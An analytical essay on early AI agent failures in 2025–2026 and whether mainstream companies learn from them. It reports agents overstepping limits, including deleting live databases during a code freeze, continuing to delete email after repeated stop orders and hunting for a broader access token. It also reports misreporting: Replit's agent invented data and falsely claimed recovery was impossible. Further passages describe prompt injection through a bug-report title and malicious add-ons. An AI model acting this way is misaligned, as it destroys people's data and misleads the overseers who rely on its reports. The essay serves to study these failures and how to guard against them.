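# Early AI agent failures and whether they make mainstream companies more careful

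## The early agent failures and who suffered them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as running commands, sending email or changing files, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. Agents came into wide use in 2025, and hobbyists and startup founders were among the first to connect them to live data with few checks. Some of them lost records or left private systems open to strangers, and a few described the damage on social media within hours. Ahmed reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) that one such post drew close to 10 million views. At about the same time, larger companies were deciding how much access to give their own agents, and they could study these failures without suffering the losses themselves. It is much less clear whether they did, or whether doing so prevented any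 harm.

### Permissions, approval steps and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The user states a task, the model produces a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. The loop can repeat hundreds of times with nobody watching.

Two kinds of control limit what an AI agent can do. Permissions determine what it is technically able to read, change or delete, regardless of its instructions. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox cannot delete a message, even if it misunderstands its task. An approval step requires a person to agree before an agent's action takes effect. Software can enforce this by holding a delete command until someone clicks a button. Many early users just typed "ask me first" into the chat. That usually works, but the instruction is only more text for the model to process, so if the model produces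 a delete command anyway, nothing holds the command back.

As an older precaution, programmers keep a test copy separate from the production system, which is the live system that customers or staff depend on. This way, a mistake made in the test copy wastes an afternoon at most.

Agents also brought a newer weakness called prompt injection. An attacker, who doesn't need a password, hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads them treats them as if they came from its user. Krebs on Security (2026) cites programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out. An assistant that manages email meets all three conditions by design.

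Krebs on Security also describes an attack of this kind that reached real users. Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort public bug reports. On 28 January 2026 someone filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a particular software package. The agent's workflow did not check titles for hostile text. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get the package into an official Cline update. As a result, thousands of computers received a second agent that had full system access and that their owners had not asked for.

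### Tail deployers and mainstream companies

Early users gave agents so much access mainly because agents are of little use without it. An assistant that can see a calendar but not change it saves very little time. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that more access makes these systems "more fun and interesting" and also more dangerous. Checks also make an agent less useful, because a person who must approve every step might as well do the job. And a hobbyist working alone has nobody to overrule them. James Wilson, technology editor of the security show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not run such an agent without first putting it on an isolated network, and that he thought many people were just starting it up on their laptops.

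A tail deployer is an early user, often a hobbyist or startup, who gives an agent far more access, with far fewer checks, than a typical company would. The name refers to the tail of a statistical distribution that ranks users by how much unchecked access they grant. A mainstream company is an established firm with ordinary security staff, procurement and compliance, whose practices are close to typical. An employee there who wanted to connect a new tool to the customer database would normally have to ask permission, and would often have to wait.

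Whether a deployment is mainstream or tail depends on what the agent can access and what checks are in place, and company size is a poor guide to either. A ten-person startup whose agent can read only a test copy is close to mainstream practice. A team inside a large bank that connects an agent to its shared mailbox without telling anyone is a tail deployer for as long as the connection lasts.

### Replit, July 2025

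Replit, a company in Foster City, California, runs an online service for building and hosting software. Its agent writes a whole application from a plain-language description, which programmers call vibe coding. *An AI coding company* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the agent's success had shifted Replit's focus from software developers towards people who know very little about coding. These customers had the least reason to think about where their live data was stored.

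The investor Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an application for that community with Replit's agent and posted about it as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows the posts in order. Lemkin had a prototype within hours. After three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, but he did not mind and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. Then he began to find invented data and reports in the application, along with false statements about a test of the code.

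He ordered a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction from his screenshots: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." On the ninth day, 18 July, he discovered that the agent had deleted the application's live database. When he asked about it, the agent confirmed the deletion and said that records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies were lost.

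The agent then told him that the data was gone for good. It said that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases, and that it had destroyed every version. Both claims were false, and by 19 July Lemkin had used the rollback successfully. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, later said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. So the agent had answered confidently without any information about recovery. That answer could easily have done more damage than the deletion, since a user who believes that nothing can be recovered may not try.

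Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's own explanation that it had "panicked" when some database queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible account, and panic is a common explanation in human writing. Outsiders also cannot reconstruct the sequence of events because, as The Stack pointed out, Lemkin did not publish his full prompts. Accounts differ even on the best-known detail, an instruction that Lemkin gave eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's own write-up links it to the freeze, while The Register links it to a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

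The causes are easier to establish than the agent's "reasons". The agent erred by running destructive commands during a freeze and then making false statements about recovery. Replit at that time used a single database for testing and live data, so an agent working on a draft could also erase live data. SaaStr admitted in its write-up that its team had never considered that the test and live databases might be the same. Lemkin also had no way to enforce the freeze. He had only ordered it in the chat, and Replit offered neither a switch to block changes nor a mode in which he could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

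Accounts of the damage differ. The *SaaStr* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reports significant data loss, which is hard to reconcile with a rollback that worked. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup. It noted that "production" was a grand word for a pet project a few days old, and that Replit's quick-start guide had described the rollback feature all along. Both points are fair, and they make the deletion a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, often by luck. They are a weaker defence of the product, because the shared database was Replit's design and exposed every customer using it to the same risk, including any with real customers of their own. Masad did not blame the user. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and Replit has since limited its agent to a read-only copy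 of production data.

### OpenClaw, early 2026

Lemkin had at least bought a product from a company that could fix it over a weekend, but the next wave of failures came from free software that people ran themselves. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and for a few days in January it was called Moltbot. It connects an AI model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, so the owner can text an assistant that runs on their own computer. The agent can read and write files, run commands, manage email and calendars, browse the web, and start work without waiting for a request.

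Within about two months, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and mark what they like, and it drew two million visitors in one week. Steinberger called it a hobby project and warned that "Most non-techies should not install this." The installer also displayed warnings, but João Cruz, a researcher at the security firm Bitsight, thinks many people clicked through them. His post *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* is the most detailed record of what happened next.

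**Open control panels.** By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Many users wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and changed that setting. Their browser then showed an error message that named an option for switching off the check on who was connecting, and users switched it off. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a". Other users put a relay program in front of the software, which made every visitor from the internet look like a local one and could remove the need for a password. Versions from before the final name change could run without a password, and people kept installing them for reasons Cruz could not identify.

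Bitsight counted 679 publicly reachable installations on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 by 8 February. The second figure is a running total of every distinct installation Bitsight saw during the period, although TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* presents both as snapshots. People kept starting and abandoning these servers, so fewer were online at any one moment. But the daily count also grew, by 177 per cent between 27 and 28 January alone. Other firms used different methods and got different totals. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives 21,639 as of 31 January, and Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, relays SecurityScorecard's figure of more than 135,000 by 12 February. A cautious estimate is that the number grew from hundreds to tens of thousands within weeks.

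Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, wrote on X that anyone who reached a badly configured panel could take every credential the agent used, read months of its owner's private messages, and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. Cruz tested his own installation by asking the agent for the secret key to its AI account. It searched through files and settings until it found the key, then displayed it.

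In these cases the agent made no error of judgement. It did what the person at the controls asked, and it had no good way to tell that the person was not its owner. It had permission to use everything the owner had connected, and the missing safeguard was a lock that a hurried user could not turn off. Attackers were certainly looking for open panels. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy server who saw the first probes arrive within minutes, some of them from people who had evidently read OpenClaw's source code. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, used the discovery of hundreds of open panels on 25 January as a case study. This is good evidence of danger, but the counts of open panels do not measure how many owners suffered a realised harm, meaning a consequence that a real party bore.

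**Malicious add-ons.** OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills", small add-ons from a public registry named ClawHub. In February 2026 researchers at the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there, about 12 per cent of the registry. These skills posed as productivity or cryptocurrency tools and installed software that steals passwords and crypto wallets. The researchers kept scanning, and their count more than doubled within 15 days. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill, and nobody reviewed the code, although app stores have screened submissions for years. Here too the agent's judgement played little part, because a skill ran with the access the owner had already granted. OpenClaw later added automatic scanning.

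**Summer Yue's inbox.** The most widely known failure was also the smallest. Yue directs alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw on her own Mac mini. She had tested the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox without problems, so she pointed it at her real one. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that this inbox held personal email. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

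The agent began deleting, and in the screenshots that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asks at 6:00 pm what is going on. Over the next three minutes she tells the agent not to do that, then to stop, then writes "STOP OPENCLAW", while it keeps issuing commands, one of them labelled "Nuclear option". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut the processes down by hand.

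Yue attributed the deletion to compaction. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software condenses the earlier part into a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. Compaction explains why the deletion started better than why it continued, since her orders to stop were the newest text in the conversation. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which responds to a plain "stop", and all of her messages contained other words. Yue was not certain of the whole story. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

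The agent's error was to delete when it should only have suggested deletions, and to continue after several orders to stop. It was able to delete because she had given it permission to, although suggesting deletions requires only permission to read. The approval step was just an instruction in a chat, as Lemkin's freeze had been seven months earlier. Afterwards the agent generated an apology and saved a rule about getting approval first to its memory file. This is an improvement because rules in that file survive compaction, but the rule is still only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete.

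Windows Central put the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete them. The visible commands moved messages to the trash, where mail services usually keep them for a while, so the lasting damage may have been slight. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the practice inbox had made her overconfident.

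Her case also best illustrates why the line between tail deployers and mainstream companies depends on how they deploy agents. She works on AI safety at one of the world's largest technology companies, yet she deployed the agent on her own machine just as a hobbyist would. Bitsight's data show a similar overlap. Most of the open installations were in the technology sector, which includes the hosting firms that rent servers to hobbyists, but Cruz also traced some to healthcare, finance, insurance and government. He took this as a sign that OpenClaw might already be running inside corporate networks.

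### Did anyone else learn?

These failures were well known. A speaker brought up Yue's inbox on the main stage at Mobile World Congress, the annual telecoms conference in Barcelona, and Chinese government agencies and state-owned firms warned their employees about OpenClaw, as Palazzolo reported in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*. Shea-Blymyer told Goldman it was good that OpenClaw had reached hobbyists first, because their experience would teach people a great deal before any large company tried such a system.

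That hope rests on two claims, and the first can be true while the second is false. The first is that other companies change what their own agents may do because of what happened to Lemkin, Yue and the owners of those open panels, which researchers call vicarious learning. The second is that these changes reduce harm. A company that reads about a deleted database and puts off its agents for a year has become more careful. But if it then connects them to everything at once, and still relies on a chat message to enforce a freeze, it has only delayed the accident until more people depend on the system.

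## The view that early failures make companies careful

The hopeful view depends on hobbyists taking up agents before mainstream companies do. Shea-Blymyer was glad that hobbyists had got to OpenClaw first because, he told Goldman, "AI systems can fail in ways we can't even imagine." If he is right, a company cannot list the dangers in advance, and somebody has to run the software to see what goes wrong. He expected hobbyists' use to reveal new security problems and something about why different language models behave as they do.

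Hobbyists are fairly well suited to exposing agent failures. They mostly put their own data at risk, while a failed experiment at a hospital would affect its patients. They also set up their agents in thousands of different ways, which should reveal more kinds of failure than one company's test laboratory would. They can publicize failures quickly, too. Lemkin posted about his deleted database within hours, whereas an established company would have had to consider lawyers and customers first. But the hobbyists themselves bear the risk, and Shea-Blymyer advised average users to stay away from OpenClaw unless they wanted to become a subject of security research.

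The view also depends on companies waiting long enough to use what hobbyists find. Ben Seri, cofounder of Zafran Security, which helps large companies find their weak points, expected them to wait. He told Goldman that nobody could squash users' curiosity about OpenClaw and that users should handle it like explosive material in a chemistry lab, but that enterprises would be much slower to adopt something so hard to control. His prediction only weakly supports the view, because a company with a procurement department is slow to adopt almost any new software and may learn nothing while it waits.

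Security suppliers have been more confident that the lessons will carry over. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* says the software "compressed years of security lessons into weeks" and calls its list of vulnerabilities "a blueprint for what we must build correctly." McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, draws lessons for businesses in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*. Both firms sell protection, so they profit when companies worry. This is a reason to discount their alarm, but it also motivates them to tell customers news they would otherwise miss.

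### Five steps

Neither Shea-Blymyer nor Seri explained how a stranger's lost data leads to a safer company. At least five things have to happen:

1. The company hears of the failure.
2. It judges the failure relevant to its own plans.
3. It identifies the right cause.
4. It changes its practice.
5. It keeps the change after the news has faded.

The argument requires a company to complete all five steps, so most companies could fail to learn even if each step is likely. If a company has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step after completing the previous ones, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it is about 59 per cent. Nobody has measured the real figures.

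Hearing about the failures was probably the easiest step for companies, because word spread well beyond the software industry. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, for example, warned of a flaw that let a malicious web page steal a visitor's access token and take over their OpenClaw installation within milliseconds. Researchers had demonstrated the attack, but the university's security office knew of no confirmed widespread use when it issued the warning.

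Relevance is more a matter of judgement, and a person can apply a lesson at work while ignoring it at home, as one founder does. Ryan Yannelli runs NextVisit, which makes record-keeping software for psychiatrists. He has type 1 diabetes, and in This Week in Startups' *When Will Openclaw go Mainstream?* (2026) he said his own agent monitors his blood sugar levels, checks that the pharmacy has stock and sends off his prescriptions. He will give almost any tool access to his personal data, but said he was "very guarded" about other people's, for reasons of compliance, ethics and security. NextVisit has released its own OpenClaw-like agent for clinicians with, he said, "a lot of guardrails." We have only his word for this, but his account fits the hopeful view's prediction that someone who takes risks with his own data will avoid taking them with patients' data.

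Identifying the right cause is harder. The Toronto notice gave sound advice to update, which fixed that flaw. But an updated agent still has all the access its owner gave it, so a reader who took the flaw to be the whole problem would have learned too little. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that unintended actions and data theft are risks of AI agents in general, which OpenClaw amplifies through its broad permissions and persistent memory. Trend Micro is another security supplier, but the earlier failures support its argument. Replit's agent, made by a different company, also had permission to delete live data, and the only safeguard was a chat message. Some problems were specific to OpenClaw, such as a control panel that accepted a one-letter password. A company that bans OpenClaw avoids those problems, but it has missed the larger cause if it then gives another agent the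 same permissions.

### The bans of January and February 2026

The best evidence that companies changed their practice is a series of bans Wired reported in February 2026. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes the Wired article at length.

Massive, a company with 20 employees, helps clients collect public data from the web. Late on 26 January, its chief executive, Jason Grad, warned staff that the software was "currently unvetted and high-risk for our environment" and told them to keep it off company hardware and away from accounts linked to their work. None of them had installed it yet. Grad told Wired that the company's policy was to "mitigate first, investigate second." He later told This Week in Startups that he sent the warning the day he first saw the tool because he knew there would be "so much temptation."

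Valere develops software for organisations including Johns Hopkins University. On 29 January an employee suggested OpenClaw in an internal channel for new technology that staff might try, and the company's president quickly replied that it was strictly banned. Guy Pistone, the chief executive, explained that an agent on one developer's machine could reach Valere's cloud services and its clients' credit card details and code. He also found it scary that the agent was good at cleaning up some of its own actions.

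A week later Pistone let Valere's research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The team advised limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel before connecting it to the internet. They also wrote that users must "accept that the bot can be tricked," for instance by prompt injection in an email. Pistone gave a team 60 days to find adequate safeguards and said Valere would give up on the software if it could not make it safe in a reasonable time. Wired's article appeared well before the 60 days ended, so it does not report whether the team succeeded.

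The Meta case is weaker evidence than its publicity suggests. An executive there told Wired anonymously that he had warned his team they could be dismissed for putting OpenClaw on their usual work laptops. He considered it unpredictable and feared a privacy breach. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, reported this as a ban by Meta as a whole, but the executive had described an order to one team. That order covered only work laptops, so it would not have stopped Summer Yue, who used her own machine.

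Larger firms in South Korea acted almost as quickly. Seo (2026) reports in *AI Freely Controls Computers* that by 8 February the internet companies Naver and Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun had told employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it restricted use on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. According to Seo, these were the first bans on a particular AI tool that Korean companies had formally announced since early 2025, when many restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek. Asia Business Daily also reported the opposite advice, that people should build and test as much as they can.

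### How far the bans support the view

These cases show that a company can react to a new danger within days, even before any of its staff have installed the software. They are much weaker evidence about typical companies, because all the companies involved are technology firms, where executives follow new software closely and employees may have a channel for suggesting it. A regional insurer has fewer people following new software. Wired was also writing about companies that had imposed restrictions, and a company that did nothing in January would not have made news, so the bans cannot be used to estimate what share of companies reacted.

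It is also doubtful how much of this caution was learned from others' failures. Massive and Valere acted before Yue lost any email, and neither Grad nor Pistone gave another organisation's accident as his reason. Grad credited his own background in security, and Pistone reasoned from what the agent would be able to access. Reports of open control panels had been circulating since 25 January and may have influenced both men. The Korean bans fit the view better because they came after two weeks of such reports, but Kakao did not mention the reports in its statement either. A simpler explanation for most of the cases is that people who were already careful rejected unvetted software that requested access to everything. That is good practice, but it would mean that hobbyists' failures played a smaller role than Shea-Blymyer hoped.

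A ban also leaves open what future agents should be allowed to do, since it only keeps one product off company machines. Redmond Channel Partner's *The Evolving MSP* (2026), written for firms that run other companies' IT, addresses the harder task of deploying an agent safely. It recommends trying OpenClaw in a separate environment with invented data, under its own account with few privileges. It also recommends requiring approval for any destructive or financially binding action, keeping clear logs, and having a simple way to shut the agent down. These measures closely address the earlier failures. An account without permission to delete would have protected Yue's inbox, and a well-documented off switch would have let her stop the agent without running to her Mac mini.

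The article takes its warning from the security firm CyberArk, which described a hypothetical case where a developer installs OpenClaw on a corporate laptop and it inherits access to source code and security keys. Companies can evidently learn from hypothetical cases too, without any hobbyist being harmed.

Of the three companies in Wired's account, only Valere is known to have begun this harder work on OpenClaw itself. Massive found a business opportunity, and by 18 February Grad was promoting ClawPod, an add-on that lets other people's OpenClaw agents retrieve web pages they couldn't otherwise open. Kakao made a similar move when it connected PlayMCP, its platform for AI tools, to OpenClaw so that users could attach services such as its calendar and messenger. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* notes that the connection relies on a one-time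 token that expires after ten minutes, which is a sensible precaution against theft. Neither company contradicted itself, since both had restricted OpenClaw only to protect their own systems, but customers who ran the agent at home still carried the risk.

Whether companies keep such changes is the hardest part to judge, and Meta is an awkward example. By March its engineers were using an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw, which became known through a security alert reported in Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The Peak's *AI agents are already clocking in to work* describes another internal tool, My Claw, which can read employees' email and documents and contact their colleagues on its own. Meta also counts the use of AI in performance reviews, so an employee could have heard one manager threaten dismissal over an agent and then found that using AI helped their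 review. The two policies are compatible because a company can set permissions and keep logs for a tool it runs itself. But the executive's order did not settle how much access an approved agent should have.

Elsewhere the bans seem to have lasted. In late September, Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that IT departments in most organisations still banned such software by default, and that organisations wanted a stronger common standard for security and governance before adopting it fully. Lin gave no figures and was announcing a product meant to solve this problem. But the account fits an early warning by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, that making such agents secure enough for business could take longer than markets realised.

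Eight months of refusal is limited evidence that companies retained a lesson, because they may not have badly wanted the software all that time. They were under pressure to want it in March, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy, as Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reported. But public interest peaked that month and had cooled substantially by the end of August, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, and a ban is much easier to keep when fewer employees are asking for an exception.

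## The view that companies dismiss early failures as amateur error

A manager who reads about Lemkin's database could respond with a ban, but could also conclude that he was careless and change nothing. Even if companies do this, they may not be wrong to. A company that dismisses the Replit deletion may be underestimating its own risk, or it may already keep its agents away from live data and have nothing to fix.

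### Distancing through differencing

Richard Cook and David Woods, American researchers who studied how organisations cope with accidents, called the mistaken kind of dismissal "distancing through differencing" in a 2006 book chapter. It happens when people who hear of an accident focus on how they differ from the victim and so miss the causes they have in common.

The chapter is based on a chemical fire at a large American factory that made high-technology products. The fire broke out in a clean room during machine maintenance, and automatic safety systems detected it, cut off the flow of chemicals and put it out. The American staff knew that the company had already had a similar fire at an overseas plant. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein recounts in Surfing Complexity's *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that they had decided it "couldn't happen here" because they thought the overseas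 workers were less skilled, less motivated and less careful. After the American fire, workers from another shift in the same area blamed it on the lower skills of the shift on duty.

Those people worked in the same building, for the same employer and on the same machines as the colleagues they were criticising, so skill was almost the only difference they could cite. The factory performed well by almost every standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of the overseas fire. One case can't show how common the habit is, but it shows that competent organisations can have it.

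Readers of the Replit story quickly distinguished vibe coding from standard AI-assisted work. In an online discussion of *I destroyed months of your work in seconds*, a news story about the deletion, one commenter called vibe coding "the Wild West of programming", in which users typically turn off approval prompts and grant the agent full access. The commenter added that standard AI-assisted work still required approval and that, as far as they knew, the approvals worked. That may describe many vibe coders, but it doesn't fit Lemkin well, because he wanted the agent to ask first and Replit gave him no way to enforce it.

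Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) also treated the incident as a lesson about vibe coding, which "may seem fun" but gives up a lot of control to an unpredictable machine. Lemkin had used Replit's rollback feature to recover his data four days earlier, but the article reported that Replit had no such feature and that everything was lost. Readers who relied on it would have learned to avoid products without backups, but not that the agent had made a false statement about recovery.

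When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, Brian Krebs of Krebs on Security saw nothing wrong with "a little schadenfreude", since the episode suited Meta's old motto of moving fast and breaking things. But he wasn't dismissing the problem, as he immediately warned that badly secured assistants were a serious matter for organisations. One of his readers came closer to dismissing it, commenting that tools like OpenClaw probably ran on cheap models, which make significantly more mistakes than a high-quality model such as Claude Opus.

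Another public deletion happened on 24 April 2026, when the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Cheap models may well make more mistakes, but an expensive one can do this much damage with a single mistake if it has permission to delete everything.

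Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account of the accident as a warning to other companies, including the "confession" the agent gave when he asked it to explain its actions. Many people responded by "publicly dunking on" both PocketOS and Railway, according to *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database*, an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter on jeremyccrane's post *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* wrote that anyone who did this was "not mature enough to be using these tools." The blog post *Bad Vibes* (2026) accused Crane of trying to shift the blame after he had trusted an untrustworthy system without guardrails.

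Both critics had a point about the engineering. The Hacker News commenter said that if an AI is physically able to misbehave, it might, which is a good reason to limit its permissions. *Bad Vibes* observed that a model cannot reliably tell when a database command is destructive, whereas ordinary software can flag potentially destructive commands before they run. Any company could use that advice, but readers who mainly conclude that Crane was a fool have little reason to apply it to themselves.

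Hochstein objects to the phrase "they should have known" because it is hard to blame someone for not knowing. *Bad Vibes* answers that everybody knew, since the stories were piling up every day. If so, that makes matters worse for the hopeful view, because Crane would have been one of the bystanders who heard about Replit, and hearing about it did not protect his database.

The online reactions are weak evidence about companies, because the people mocking Crane and Lemkin were speaking for themselves. The reactions show only that a manager who wanted to dismiss the failures could find excuses for doing so. Amazon blamed "user error" for an incident involving its own AI coding tool, but it was explaining its own accident rather than dismissing someone else's. The bans on OpenClaw and Railway's response to PocketOS are evidence against a general claim that companies ignore such failures. Railway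 could have left the blame with its customer, but it changed its system to make deletion safer, and Hochstein said he was heartened by this.

### Normalisation of deviance

Besides distancing itself from other people's bad outcomes, a company can draw too much comfort from its own good ones. The best-known study of how this happens is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan, a sociologist, described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard gradually become an organisation's ordinary practice.

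Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights, especially cold ones, hot gas got past the first ring in a joint. Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy* that the first time this happened, engineers ran tests, concluded that they knew the cause, and accepted the damage. The next few launches went well, but then the damage recurred. The second ring held each time, and NASA waived its seal requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers also added heat-resistant putty, and that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

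In each round, staff acknowledged a sign of danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. But they judged new damage against what they had accepted in the previous round, so the standard loosened a little each time without anyone deciding to loosen it much. By 1986 NASA was accepting a risk that its 1977 standards would have ruled out.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", since engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. In her chapter *System Effects*, she adds that every mission produced anomalies on many parts of the shuttle. At the time, O-ring damage was one of many anomalies, though it looks like an obvious warning now. Engineers did warn about the cold before Challenger's last launch, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers.

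The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, whose main argument Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger wrote that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though the model will not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Most runs still end well, so companies relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time."

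For example, suppose a company requires an employee to approve every task its agent carries out. The employee approves 100 tasks without seeing a bad one. The approvals look like a waste of wages, so the company drops them for routine work and, after another good month, for everything. But suppose the agent does something disastrous once in every 1,000 tasks on average. The chance of 100 clean tasks in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, so even an agent this dangerous would usually produce the same clean record. At 50 tasks a day, it would cause a disaster every 20 days on average. The company would need about 3,000 clean tasks in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

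Even that calculation is generous because it holds only if future tasks resemble past ones, and Yue's real inbox did not resemble her practice one. Prompt injection is even harder to predict, since thousands of runs without an attacker reveal very little about the first run with one. Rehberger complains that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

His comparison with NASA is imperfect. The shuttle's engineers had damaged parts in front of them and had to sign a document accepting the risk. A company whose agent has never caused trouble has no damage to inspect or risk to sign for, so it might relax its precautions faster. Clean runs are also evidence, and acting on them is often sensible. A company can reasonably stop requiring approval for every command from an agent that can only change a test copy, particularly since people who approve hundreds of harmless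 commands tend to stop reading them. Rehberger's argument is strongest where a company removes the approval step and leaves the agent's permissions as broad as before. The passages Willison quotes include no estimate of how many companies have done this, although experiments on near misses have found that people tend to treat a lucky escape as a success.

Willison also worried that people might not care unless a prompt injection attack made headlines and caused real economic harm. The attack on Cline seven weeks later made headlines, but Krebs on Security described no financial losses from it, so it hardly showed whether he was right.

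Others also doubt that people learn much from warnings alone. The O'Reilly article describes a major failure that its writer contributed to and still remembers with horror, and says the memory guided them every time they touched a live system afterwards. A headline about somebody else's database is unlikely to have the same effect. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, written a month before the Replit deletion, Goedecke, who worked on AI at GitHub, suspected that "the real lessons have to be learned the hard way." Goedecke pointed out that the first railway disaster with mass casualties came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive, and the first such airline disaster came 11 years after the first passenger flight.

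Goedecke did expect governments and large companies to be careful about which model they used, choosing a proven, safe one for any high-stakes system. Yet his best guess at the first disaster was that a government or company would connect an agent to a debt-recovery, healthcare or housing system, where it would harass people, deny them cover or evict them. Both predictions could come true, because choosing a good model doesn't limit what the agent has permission to do.

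### When dismissal is justified

Still, a company can be right to dismiss an accident. The Replit deletion required an agent that could change a live database. A company whose agents work only on test copies, through accounts that cannot touch live records, could not suffer the same loss. If it also keeps working backups out of the agents' reach, it could recover even if those restrictions failed. Its security staff have limited time, and they would waste it by treating every amateur's accident as new information.

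The O'Reilly article gives this defence some support. It argues that the causes of the PocketOS deletion had, at first glance, very little to do with AI. The agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, that gave far more access than it needed and had not expired. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume deleted both. Good security teams guarded against such problems long before agents existed. The article also cites a report by DORA, a research programme on software development, which found that AI amplifies a team's existing habits, good or bad. If so, a disciplined company faces less risk from the same agent than a careless one.

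Cook and Woods would not object to this. They accepted that every accident is unique at one level of analysis and resembles others at another. A difference matters only if it would have prevented the accident or limited the damage. The American workers' belief in their own skill did neither, but the equipment that cut off the chemicals would presumably have worked no matter who was on duty.

But PocketOS might have offered the same defence the day before its accident. It had a separate test system and had confined the agent's task to it. According to O'Reilly, the agent even started with a token that limited what it could do. When it ran into a problem, it searched for another token and found one that worked on the live system. The article also describes a client's agent that had recently done the same. PocketOS had backups too, but they disappeared with everything else.

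Backups had also failed two months earlier at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. According to its founder's account in the AI Incident Database, a Claude Code agent wiped the live course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automated snapshots were lost too. Amazon's cloud service helped restore the database in about 24 hours, after the founder upgraded to a support plan that added 10 per cent to the bill. O'Reilly warns that customers of Amazon and similar providers should expect data deleted with a valid token to be gone unless they have their own backups. The founder was therefore lucky, as was Crane, whose data Railway managed to recover.

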